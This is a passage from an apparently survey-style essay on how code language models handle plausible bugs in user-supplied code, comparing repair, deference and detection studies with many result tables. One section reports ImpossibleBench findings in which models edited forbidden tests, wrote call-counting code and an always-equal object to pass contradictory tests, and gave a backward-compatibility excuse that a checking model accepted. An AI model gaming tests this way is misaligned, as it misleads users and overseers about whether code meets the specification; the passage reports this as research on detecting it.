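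Neither experiment used code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested code review and found that models rate the same change to a program as more correct when it appears in their own turn than in the user's. A tendency to treat the user's draft as the model's own can't explain why plain continuation fails for CodeGen and InCoder, which were never trained on conversations and have no turns to tell apart. That explanation could apply to a chat model if an editor places the user's code at the start of the model's reply, as in Tsui's harder condition.

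Models don't always correct errors in a user's message either. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) gave five models faulty Python programs with a diagnosis of the bug, which was sometimes wrong. The models overwhelmingly identified the wrong diagnoses as wrong when asked separately, but tended to follow them when asked to repair the program, and the open models did worse than with no diagnosis. A diagnosis is an explicit request, unlike a wrong operator left in the code without comment, so the pressure to comply is greater here. But the result shows that a model can act on an error it is able to recognise, even when it is free to change every line.

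In that experiment, most models' repairs got worse as Jaiswal and colleagues raised the reasoning level on a sample of 100 problems, because the models reached their token limit before writing any code. The decline is evidence more about the token limit than about reasoning, and it doesn't contradict Tsui's results.

### What a change of prompt alone achieves

Some of the gains above came from extra models or extra training. Removing the faulty code needs neither, and it raised CodeGen-16B's score on buggy-HumanEval from 4.4 to 20.2. But at best it restores what the model could do without any help from the user.

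A second request can do better. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 recent contest problems, then started a new request with the problem and the draft and asked for a final program. The reviewer could return the draft or change it, but could not run it. The results were:

| Draft by | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
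|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired nearly two thirds of its own wrong drafts when only the prompt changed. The mistakes were natural ones, on problems published after its training, so memory can't explain the repairs. GPT-5.5 might have solved some of the same problems without the draft, which Xiang and colleagues did not test. Still, the small CodeGen models did worse with a faulty draft than with none, whereas in this study Claude scored almost as well when it started from GPT-5.5's drafts (89.7%) as when it wrote its own programs (91.4%), even though more than a quarter of the drafts were wrong.

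The exact wording seems to matter less once a prompt asks for a check. In Farrag's experiment, the models accepted 1.0% of the faulty programs when asked only for a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain and fix the fault. The instruction to write correct code helped Codex only a little, but Codex had not been trained to follow such instructions.

None of these experiments tests one model on the same faulty prefix in both formats, once asking it to continue the code and once asking for the whole function, without hinting that the code may be wrong. That comparison would directly measure the effect of the format. A small example from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the format would not explain every failure. GPT-4o had to adapt a function that needed a bitwise "or", and it could change any line. It wrote the right operator when the original had a blank or an implausible minus sign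 in that place, but it kept a plausible plus sign.

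## The view that a model should usually keep the user's code

People who think a model should usually keep the user's code start from the risk that a model that can return the whole function can also break correct code. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, it fixed 3 wrong ones and broke 13 correct ones. This view is about how models should behave, so the low scores of CodeGen and InCoder, which nobody had trained to respect a user's decisions, are not evidence for or against it.

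### Why the user's code may be right

Code usually contains decisions that the description leaves out, such as how to round a number or what to return for an empty list. A model that discards the user's code has to guess all of them.

Code that looks wrong may also be deliberate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published guidelines for its models, has an example much like this one:

```python
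def find_minimum(values):
    lowest = 0
    for v in values:
        if v < lowest:
            lowest = v
    return lowest
```

The second line can be correct even though it looks like a bug, since the function returns 0 for [3, 5] and 0 isn't in the list. If the list holds the successive balances of an account that opened empty, 0 is the right answer because the account was at its lowest when it opened. Similarly, `total -= x` is correct if the user records expenses as positive numbers and wants to calculate their effect on a balance.

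When a docstring contradicts the code, the docstring may be wrong. A programmer who changes a function from adding to subtracting can easily forget to update a docstring that asks for a sum. A model that follows the docstring would then undo the programmer's change. The operator-change benchmark leaves out this possibility because it treats every description as correct.

Most code is probably correct, so even a fairly accurate model would raise many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain a wrong operator, and a model objects to 90% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the correct ones. It objects to 18 faulty drafts and 49 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of its objections are mistaken. If 200 of the drafts were faulty, it would object to 180 faulty drafts and 40 correct ones, and only 18% of its objections would be mistaken.

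### Draft code as a hint

Dinh and colleagues agree that a draft is evidence, describing it as a user's good-faith effort to show the programming tool the intended solution. But they treat it only as a hint, so they conclude that the tool should suggest a change where part of the draft seems unintended, instead of continuing blindly. An editor could display the suggestion as it already displays spelling corrections and missing imports.

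Openly suggesting a change addresses much of the case for deference, because the user's code stays as it is until the user accepts the change. False alarms are still a problem, since people soon stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Discarding the draft as a fallback is wasteful when the draft was fine.

### What repair costs when the prefix is correct

Dinh and colleagues also ran their repair methods on correct prefixes. The pass@1 scores for CodeGen-2B, in %, were:

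| Method | buggy-HumanEval, correct prefix | buggy-HumanEval, faulty prefix | buggy-FixEval, correct prefix | buggy-FixEval, faulty prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 54.9 | 3.1 | 37.8 | 4.3 |
| Rewriting-then-completion | 49.6 | 24.9 | 37.0 | 7.2 |
| Completion-then-rewriting | 27.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 4.7 |
| Removal-then-completion | 9.3 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Rewriting a suspicious line before completion lowers the score on buggy-HumanEval by 5.3 points. Running the repair model RealiT on the finished program lowers it by 27.2 points, so RealiT must have broken about half of the programs that worked, or more if it also fixed some that didn't. The score after repair is about the same whether or not there was a fault to repair. With the smaller CodeGen-350M, it was slightly higher for faulty prefixes (22.5) than for correct ones (22.2). On buggy-FixEval, RealiT cut that model's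 score on correct prefixes from 27.6 to 3.7.

Removal costs 45.6 points on correct prefixes from buggy-HumanEval, because it throws away all the help the draft had given.

### Changing only what looks very unlikely

A tool can limit the damage by leaving most drafts alone. The rewriting method can treat a token as a potential bug only if its surprise score is above a chosen threshold. In Dinh and colleagues' illustration, the `==` scored 0.94, so the tool would rewrite that line at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.95.

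They tried four thresholds on buggy-FixEval with CodeGen-2B. At 0 the method alters every prefix, and at 1 it alters none. The pass@1 scores, in %, were:

| Threshold | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prefix | 8.6 | 14.6 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Faulty prefix | 8.6 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

A threshold of 0.9 lowers the score by only 0.8 points on correct prefixes and raises it by 2.9 on faulty ones, which Dinh and colleagues consider a relatively good balance. It does better than 0.3 on both kinds of prefix, so the extra changes made at the lower threshold did a lot of harm and no measurable good. The best setting was therefore fairly reluctant to change the user's code. Even so, the 2.9-point gain is small compared with the 33.5 points lost to the faults.

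A threshold also can't separate mistakes from unusual choices, because the score measures only how unlikely a token is under the model. In the unusual but correct version of `below_zero`, where the variable holds the negative of the balance, the `-=` might well score as high as a real mistake.

### How common faults must be for repair to pay

Whether a repair method helps overall depends on how many prefixes are faulty. Let q be the share of faulty prefixes. On buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen-2B's expected score without repair is

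54.9(1 − q) + 3.1q

and with rewriting first it is

49.6(1 − q) + 24.9q

The two are equal when the loss on correct prefixes matches the gain on faulty ones:

5.3(1 − q) = 21.8q

q = 5.3 / (5.3 + 21.8) ≈ 0.196

Rewriting first therefore pays once about 20% of prefixes are faulty. If 10% are faulty, it lowers the expected score from 49.7 to 47.1, and if 30% are faulty, it raises it from 39.4 to 42.2. The same calculation for all three methods gives:

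| Method | Points lost on correct prefixes | Points gained on faulty prefixes | Share of faulty prefixes at which it starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting-then-completion | 5.3 | 21.8 | 20% |
| Completion-then-rewriting | 27.2 | 20.5 | 57% |
| Removal-then-completion | 45.6 | 6.2 | 88% |

On buggy-FixEval, the figures are 22%, 98% and 87%. For CodeGen-2B on buggy-HumanEval, rewriting first scores higher than repairing afterwards on both kinds of prefix, so repairing afterwards is not the best choice at any fault rate.

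It is unknown how often the code users give a model contains bugs. Dinh and colleagues note that bugs are infrequent in natural code but may be more frequent in work in progress. They also cite a company's blog post that gives a figure of 70 bugs per 1,000 lines. If each line independently had a 7% chance of containing a bug, about 20% of three-line prefixes (1 − 0.93³) and 44% of eight-line ones would contain at least one. At those rates, rewriting the prefix before completing it would help more than it hurt. But bugs tend to cluster, and the figure covers all kinds of bug, many of which this method couldn't fix.

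The calculation also treats both kinds of failure as equally bad, but a user may mind more when a tool breaks correct code than when it fails to fix the user's own mistake. If breaking correct code counts double, rewriting first is better only above 33%. If it counts half, perhaps because the tool shows every change and the user can undo it with one key, the threshold falls to 11%.

For removal, the share also falls with a better model, from 88% with CodeGen-2B to 76% with CodeGen-16B, or 72% by the scores Wang and colleagues report for the larger model. But the tests check only what the description requires, and the argument for keeping the user's code is mostly about things the description doesn't require.

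The review experiment by Xiang and colleagues allows a similar estimate for recent models. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts and broke 6% of its correct ones, so its review would do more good than harm if more than about 7% of drafts were wrong. For GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude's drafts, the threshold is about 29%. Only 8.6% of those drafts were wrong, so the review did more harm than good. The second estimate is rough because it is based on only ten wrong drafts.

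### Correcting silently, giving notice or asking

A model that suspects `total -= x` is wrong has options besides keeping the operator and silently replacing it. A silent correction is convenient if the user made a mistake, but the user won't learn of the mistake and may repeat it elsewhere. If the minus sign was deliberate, the correction makes the program wrong, and the user has no reason to check that line. Silently compensating with `return -total` may be even worse, because it preserves what the user wrote but probably not what they intended.

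The model can change the code and say so, or leave it alone and describe the problem. Either way, the user has one more sentence to read. Asking first avoids a wrong guess but interrupts the work every time, including the many times when the answer is obvious. It makes most sense when a wrong guess would be hard to undo, and a change to one operator in an editor is easy to undo.

OpenAI's guidelines of October 2025 follow much the same reasoning. Under them, models should weigh the problems a wrong assumption could cause against the inconvenience of a question, and should usually attempt the task and state what they assumed. If the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards asking before it takes any action that could cause problems.

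The guidelines apply a stricter rule to `find_minimum`. A developer asks the model to add type annotations (labels for the kind of value each variable holds) and to output only the code. The approved answer adds the annotations and leaves the suspected bug in place. OpenAI counts changing the starting value to infinity as a violation, even though that would make the function return the true minimum. When a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug in place, but warn that the function may return 0 for a list of positive numbers.

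This is a strong form of deference, but adding annotations is a narrower task than completing a function. The developer asked for the same program with annotations, whereas someone who asks for a function that sums a list wants one that works. OpenAI also tells models to consider the intent behind a request, not only its literal wording. That guidance makes it hard to defend leaving `-=` in the finished function without mentioning it, at least in a chat.

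Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models also favour telling the user about problems in the code. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reason that a user probably wants the code as a whole to work, so Claude should "point out (but not necessarily fix)" other bugs it sees while fixing one. If the user wants a fix done in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more often than necessary on simple tasks.

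So both companies ask for roughly what Dinh and colleagues recommended, which is to tell the user about the problem and let them decide. This is harder with inline completion, because the output goes straight into the file and the model has nowhere else to mention the problem. The editor would have to provide a place, for example by showing the correction as a separate suggestion.

Guidelines describe what the companies want, and models may behave differently. OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* partly a target for future behaviour. It has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Asking the user also has drawbacks in practice. In its advice on prompting GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI warns that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and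 suggests letting it make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks.

### When the tests contradict the specification

A user can also decide in advance which part of the prompt the model should follow if parts conflict. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined how well this works when unit tests contradict the written task. From two existing benchmarks, they took 103 hard single-function programming problems and 349 tasks based on real software projects. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests so that no solution that followed the written task could pass.

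In one version, Zhong and colleagues altered a single test so that its expected result is wrong. For example, one problem is to count the integers in a range that have as many even digits as odd ones and are divisible by a given number. For multiples of 3 between 10 and 20, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test gives it as three. In the other version, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so that the same call has to return two different results.

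A program that passes must therefore violate the specification or exploit the tests, so Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks passed the cheating rate. Some models edited the tests, although the prompt forbade it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and gave a different answer on the second call. GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so that it would match two different expected values. A model probably would not write such code unless it had detected the contradiction.

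The looser prompts told the model to implement the function according to the specification and not to modify the tests, and the loosest also told it to pass them all. The strict prompt told it to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if any were flawed, and not to shape the code to fit them. With contradictory pairs of tests, the cheating rates in % were:

| Tasks | Model | Looser prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt and a way to stop |
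|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 | not reported |
| Single functions | o3 | over 85 | 33 | not reported |
| Real projects | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 | 9 |
| Real projects | o3 | not reported | 49 | 12 |
| Real projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 | much smaller effect |

On single functions, clear instructions for handling the conflict almost eliminated the behaviour in GPT-5, with no statistically significant effect on scores for the unaltered problems. The looser prompt, which mentioned only the specification, left the rate above 85% for both GPT-5 and o3, so these models relied heavily on the tests unless told not to.

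In real projects, the same kind of instruction helped much less, and the OpenAI models responded better to having a fixed phrase they could submit to flag the task for a human and end the attempt. This option is similar to asking the user, and the result suggests that some models that seem to insist on a bad solution would report the problem if they had a way to.

Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered scores on the unaltered tasks. Deleting a draft has the same drawback.

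These results don't show how the same models would treat a wrong operator in a draft. After each failed attempt, the models saw which tests they had failed and could try again. This put them under constant pressure to satisfy the tests, which a draft doesn't do. Across all the models, allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory project tasks from 33% to 38%. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

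A good reason for keeping existing code can lead to a wrong program. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the task was to update part of the web framework Django to use the current setting name `database` instead of the outdated `db`. An altered test required the old name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave priority to the old name, which contradicted the task, and justified it as backward compatibility, meaning that programs written for the old version would still work. When the researchers had another Claude model check the work for cheating, that model accepted the explanation.

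## Whether models can tell that the operator is wrong

A model that writes `return total` after `total -= x` may have missed the error, or it may have given the minus sign a very low probability and then continued as usual. The finished program is the same either way, but the remedy is different. A model that misses the error needs better training in reading code, whereas one whose probabilities already indicate it may only need a different prompt, or an editor that uses those probabilities.

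Three of the four views depend on whether models can tell that the operator is wrong. The format view assumes that models would correct the operator if they could, which requires them to detect the error. Chen and colleagues could call Codex misaligned only if it could distinguish the relevant situations. A model can't defer to the user's minus sign in any meaningful sense if it can't tell that the sign is odd. The non-reaction view is compatible with either answer, because it concerns only the code that the model writes after the operator.

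### How improbable the wrong operator is

The rewriting method described earlier includes a simple test of detection called the surprise score, which is the probability the model assigns to its most likely token minus the probability it assigns to the token in the code. In the example from Dinh and colleagues, the wrong `==` scored 0.94 because the model assigned it a probability of 0.01 and assigned `!=` 0.95.

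The subtraction matters because a low probability alone is a poor sign of a mistake. Suppose a programmer names a variable `gap`, which the model gave a probability of 0.01, while the most probable name, `distance`, had 0.20. The score is only 0.19, although `gap` was as improbable as the wrong operator. A token scores high only where the model gave a different token a probability close to 1.

The highest-scoring line was the faulty one in about 82% of the buggy-HumanEval cases, so a language model from 2023 or earlier already had the information needed to locate most reversed operators.

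Every prefix in the test contained a fault, so this figure measures only the ability to locate one. Some of the successes are also luck, since a random guess would pick the right line of a four-line prefix a quarter of the time and of a one-line prefix every time.

The results on correct prefixes are better evidence of detection. With rewriting first, CodeGen-2B lost only 5.3 points on them. It would probably have lost many more if the software had replaced a line in every correct prefix, because the replacement lines were often bad. The scores must therefore have been lower for most correct prefixes than for most faulty ones.

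It is less clear why the wrong operators were improbable. The model may have used the docstring, or `!=` may be more common than `==` after two nested loops. Running the same test without the docstring would help separate these explanations, but Dinh and colleagues do not report doing so. The difference matters in practice because a model that relies on operator frequency will miss a wrong operator that is common in such code.

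The 82% is compatible with the finding that CodeGen-2B's most common completion stayed the same in 90% of the failures, because a language model does not act on its earlier predictions. Once `==` is in the text, the model predicts what follows a text that contains `==`, however improbable that operator was, and the best prediction is often ordinary code. The model can therefore give the operator a very low probability and still write the usual ending.

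### What happens when the faulty line is known

Knowing the faulty line in advance, as mentioned earlier, raised CodeGen-2B's score only a little. Dinh and colleagues took it to be the first line that differed from the reference prefix in more than spacing or comments. The pass@1 scores on buggy-HumanEval, in %, were:

| Code model | Line chosen by probability | Line known from the reference | Reference prefix |
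|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 14.1 | 22.1 | 43.0 |
| CodeGen-2B | 24.9 | 29.6 | 54.9 |
| InCoder-1B | 9.1 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| InCoder-6B | 16.4 | 28.5 | 50.6 |

Locating the fault was therefore not the main obstacle for CodeGen-2B. It mattered more for the two InCoder models, where knowing which line was faulty closed a little over a third of the gap to the reference score.

The rest of the gap comes from the rewriting. The two prefixes differ in a single operator, so correcting it would restore the reference prefix and its score. The method instead deletes the whole line, and InCoder-6B generates a new one without the old one in its input. The new line can easily lose a correct variable name or condition along with the wrong operator.

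A less destructive repair was available, because the scoring step already supplies a replacement token. In the example, the software could have exchanged `==` for the model's favourite, `!=`, and left the rest of the line alone. If the favourite were always the original operator, and the method found the right line 82% of the time, CodeGen-2B would score roughly

0.82 × 54.9 + 0.18 × 3.1 ≈ 45.6

The real score would be lower, since the favourite token will sometimes be wrong. Dinh and colleagues do not report trying this.

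On buggy-FixEval, CodeGen-2B scored lower when the line to repair was taken from the reference (3.3) than when it was chosen by probability (7.2) or when nothing was repaired (4.3). Dinh and colleagues explain that the first difference between two submissions may not be the mistake, and that a programmer may have changed several lines. The same problem affects the method's 53% success rate in finding the faulty line on buggy-FixEval, because they used the first meaningful difference as the right answer there too. In some of the apparent misses, the method may have found the real bug on another line.

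Real mistakes may also involve several tokens. Scoring each line by the average of its non-zero token scores, instead of the highest, raised CodeGen-2B's result on buggy-FixEval from 7.2 to 7.9 but lowered it on buggy-HumanEval from 24.9 to 23.0. Dinh and colleagues suggest that averaging weakens the signal from a single wrong operator but helps when the fault spans several tokens.

### Choosing between a real bug and its fix

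Two studies have tested whether models prefer real bugs or their fixes. In both, the model receives only the correct code above a line and has to write the line itself. The results can therefore show whether its probabilities favour correct code, but not how it would react to a mistake the user has already made.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used 16,899 bugs from Java projects, each of which a programmer later fixed by changing one statement. They compared the next 64 tokens each model generated with the bug and the fix. The larger Codex model reproduced the bug in 4,452 cases, a ratio of 1.96 to the 2,267 cases where it produced the fix, and wrote something else in the other 10,180. Across all the models tested, the ratio ranged from 1.30 for CodeGen-16B to 2.10 for the smallest model.

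The collection contains only places where a programmer had made a mistake, so these ratios don't mean that Codex usually writes more bugs than correct code. Some of the mistakes were also hard for people to find. The bugs that Codex reproduced had lasted a median of 265 commits (saved changes) before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix.

Codex was about as confident when it wrote a bug as when it wrote a fix, so an editor could not have used low confidence to flag the bugs. But these completions came from different places in different files, so the comparison doesn't show which of two versions of the same line Codex would give a higher probability.

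*Model See, Model Do?*, by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, makes that comparison on the same 16,899 pairs with five small open models. A model may prefer a line just because it saw that line in training, so the researchers first searched for both versions of each line in an index of The Stack v2, a collection of public code on which all five models had trained. The index stores fingerprints of 50-character stretches, so the researchers extended lines shorter than 99 characters to that length with surrounding code, enough to contain at least one indexed stretch if the code was in the collection. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

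They then computed the probability of every token in both versions and combined the probabilities in several ways. For StarCoder2-7B, the share of pairs in which each measure favoured the fix, in %, was:

| Measure | Only fix seen | Only bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 68 | 78 | 73 | 76 |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 62 | 44 | 51 | 57 |
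| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 60 | 38 | 49 | 54 |

The lowest token probability favoured the fix whichever version had been in the training data, and the results for the other models were similar. Buggy lines tended to contain one token with an especially low probability, which is close to what Dinh and colleagues measured. Memorisation can't explain the preference where neither version was in the training data, and length can't explain it because the fixes tended to be longer and so had more chances to contain an improbable token. The two averages gave a much weaker preference, and they favoured the bug when only the bug had been in the training data.

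The percentages based on the lowest token probability probably leave out many pairs. For changed numbers where the model had seen only the fix, Mellum-4B preferred one version in 35 pairs by the lowest probability and in 118 by the geometric mean. The missing pairs probably tied because their least probable token was one that both versions share.

The type of bug matters too. When the fix replaced an operator, all the models strongly favoured the fix. This held whichever version they were given, and whether the researchers used the lowest probability or the geometric mean. The result agrees with the high success rate on buggy-HumanEval and suggests that reversed operators are among the easier mistakes to detect.

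The models strongly favoured the bug when the fix changed a unary operator, which acts on a single value, such as Java's `!` for "not". Mellum-4B favoured the bug in 18 pairs and the fix in 5, even though its training data contained the fixes and not the bugs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the buggy pattern may be more common in the training data as a whole. Another possible explanation is that the code above a condition often doesn't show whether the programmer wants it to be true or false. The 23 pairs are too few to support either explanation well.

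### Why models still write the bug

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had the models write five completions for each line. The completions matched the bug much more often than the fix, even when the training data contained only the fix. The researchers conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug.

That conclusion goes too far, because the lowest token probability is not what determines which line a model writes. The probability of a whole line is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each version has three tokens:

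| Version | Token probabilities | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Bug | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.081 |

The fix scores better when the two versions are compared by their least probable token, yet at a temperature of 1 the model will write the bug three times as often. Both results follow from the same predictions, so the model isn't failing to act on a preference for the fix. The probabilities are still useful. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest using measures like this to rank several candidate completions, which might let a code editor reject a line with one very improbable token.

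A description of the missing line also helps. Jesse and colleagues had another model write a short comment about the correct code and placed it above the line. With this comment, the larger Codex model produced 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, which lowered its ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.03. The comment may have given away part of the answer, since it was based on the fix. But when the comment described the buggy line instead, the ratio still fell to about 1.6. The same buggy-line comments raised CodeGen-16B's ratio from 1.30 to about 1.5.

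### Asking whether code matches its description

The most direct test is to show a model the description and the code and ask whether they agree. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, did this with HumanEval problems in six programming languages. They made one small change to a correct solution and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer with a single number, 1 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. They counted only problems for which the model had accepted the unchanged solution. The shares of changed programs that the models rejected, in %, were:

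| Change | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator, such as `+` to `-` | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Comparison, such as `<` to `>=` | 25.7 | 81.5 |
| Number, such as 10 to 9 | 20.7 | 84.0 |
| Deleted line | 51.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-4 could thus detect most wrong operators in 2023, the year Dinh and colleagues published their results for much smaller models. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Both models missed more changed comparisons than changed arithmetic operators.

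GPT-3.5's average score rose from 33% to 85% when the prompt included one worked example. But the example showed a faulty program and gave "2" as the right answer. Since the score counts only faulty programs, a model that always answered "2" would get 100%. The example may have taught GPT-3.5 what to look for, or it may only have made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "2".

Models can struggle to judge changes to comparison operators even when they see the original code beside the changed version. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) covers the task of judging whether a change affects what the program does. The method based on language models was right for 91.3% of replaced comparison operators in Java and 83.5% in C. Models with further training did best, and prompting alone did worst for most types of change.

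### Detecting faults and rejecting correct code

A high detection rate means little unless the model also accepts correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore tested models on both a correct and a faulty solution to each problem. For the MBPP problems, they built the faulty programs by joining faulty code to the rest of the correct solution. Those programs closely resemble what a model produces when it ignores a fault in the prefix.

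With a plain yes-or-no question, the results in % were:

| Model | HumanEval: faulty accepted | HumanEval: correct rejected | MBPP: faulty accepted | MBPP: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 26.2 | 3.7 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 | 25.6 | 10.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 | 57.3 | 3.6 | 74.7 |

On MBPP, Llama accepted about as few faulty programs as GPT-4o did, but it accepted only 25.3% of the correct ones, compared with 64.1% for GPT-4o. Much of Llama's apparent skill therefore comes from its tendency to reject programs whether or not they are correct. GPT-4o clearly distinguishes correct programs from faulty ones, although it also rejects many correct ones.

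GPT-4o became stricter when asked for an explanation, accepting none of the faulty MBPP programs but rejecting 74.1% of the correct ones. Jin and Chen reduced these false rejections by having the model propose a fix, then running the original program and the fix on tests. If the original passed and behaved like the fix, their software overruled the rejection. On HumanEval, with a prompt that also asked for a fix, this cut GPT-4o's false rejections from 70.7% to 23.2% and raised its acceptance of faulty programs only from 0% to 1.8%.

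A correct rejection also doesn't prove that the model found the faulty operator. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' explanations with the known type of fault. The explanations nearly always described the symptom, such as a wrong result, correctly. But they named the right type of fault in only about 47% of cases for wrong operators, compared with 81% for missing steps.

This grading probably makes the models look worse than they are. In one example that Jin and Chen print, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. A programmer could have fixed the function from the model's explanation, which identified that condition and gave 0 as the correct stopping value. The explanation still counted as a mismatch because it called the fault missing logic instead of a wrong value.

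### Current models and the order of the answer

Some recent models detect nearly all such faults and seldom reject correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models to judge, without running the code, whether circuit designs written in Verilog met their specifications. In one set of 114 pairs of faulty and correct designs, language models had written most of the bugs. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faulty designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4 also missed 3.5% but rejected 28.9% of the correct designs.

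Mahmud could compare bugs written by a model with single-operator changes for 42 designs. Across all models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 operator changes (1.8%) and 28 of 504 of the other bugs (5.6%). Mahmud suggests that operator changes are easier to catch because each is one visibly wrong token, while a model-written bug sits in code generated to look right. The operator-change test therefore uses one of the easiest kinds of fault to detect, at least when reviewers are asked directly.

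A model may still fail to use this ability if it has to answer before it reasons. In Mahmud's usual format, models gave the verdict first and the reason afterwards. In 15 responses, the reason supported the opposite verdict. Gemma 4 31B, for example, called a design correct and then explained that the design computed XOR although the specification required XNOR, the reverse operation. When the models gave the reason first, they judged all 15 designs correctly.

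Mahmud tested this further with three models that often rejected correct code. Having them give the reason before the verdict raised their accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic step by step, while still giving the verdict first, lowered it by 1 point. Making both changes raised it by 11 to 16 points. In a test of three commercial models, taking a majority vote over five answers did not help because the five usually agreed.

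Plain continuation, like giving the verdict first, leaves the model no room to reason before answering. A model that misses the wrong operator under either format may therefore still be able to detect it, but only if it writes out the steps first.

A model may also need a reason to check. In all of these reviews, the model was asked whether the code was correct, which doesn't happen when it is asked to complete a function. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and two other recent models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. They asked the models to write a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do that software can check against the code. A wrong program should fail the check if the specification follows the requirement.

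Some wrong programs satisfied their specifications, which were either too weak to expose the bug or described what the faulty code did. For the summing function with `-=`, a specification of the second kind would require the negative of the sum. Having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone before it used the code did not fully solve the problem. The programs were real contest submissions with many kinds of mistake, so the result may not hold for a single reversed operator. It does show that even recent models can treat faulty code as a guide to what the user wants when they haven't been asked to judge the code.

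## How newer models handle wrong code that looks plausible

A reversed operator is one of the easier faults to detect because it often looks wrong in context. Code copied from another program can be wrong in a less visible way. It may work correctly by itself but break a requirement of the program it was copied into, a fault that Zhang and colleagues call a context adaptation bug. In January 2026 they published tests of four models released in late 2024 and 2025, none of which reasons before it answers. The models could rewrite any line, but when they failed, they had usually copied the bug.

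### A plausible plus sign

In the opening example, a programmer stores several yes-or-no settings in one number, with one binary digit for each setting. Suppose that 1 stands for permission to read, 2 for permission to write and 4 for permission to delete, so a status of 3 allows reading and writing. The programmer needs a method that adds a permission to a status and finds some code which, in simplified form, is this:

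```python
def add(states, stat):
    return states + stat
```

The method works for a status of 1 and a new permission of 2, because 1 + 2 = 3. But if the status is already 3, adding the write permission again gives 5, and the user can read and delete but not write. The right operator is bitwise "or" (`|`), which switches on every setting that either number contains, so `3 | 2` is still 3.

All four models kept the plus sign, although Zhang and colleagues had also given them the class (a group of related methods) that the code had to fit into. GPT-4o gave this wrong operator a probability of 100%. But when the researchers replaced the plus sign with a blank or with another wrong operator, the minus sign, GPT-4o wrote the bitwise "or".

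GPT-4o could therefore work out the right operator from the class. A minus sign in a method called `add` is wrong whatever the rest of the program does, so the model can correct it from the method alone. The plus sign suits the method's name and is a reasonable way to combine two numbers, and only the wider program shows that it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't take the wider program into account because the plus sign looks right within the method.

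The `-=` in the summing function is more like the minus sign here, since the function's description is enough to show that it is wrong. If the explanation is right, the 2023 operator-change test would be the easier kind of problem for newer models.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o copies what it receives unless something marks a place as doubtful, as both the blank and the minus sign do. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

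### Building plausible bugs

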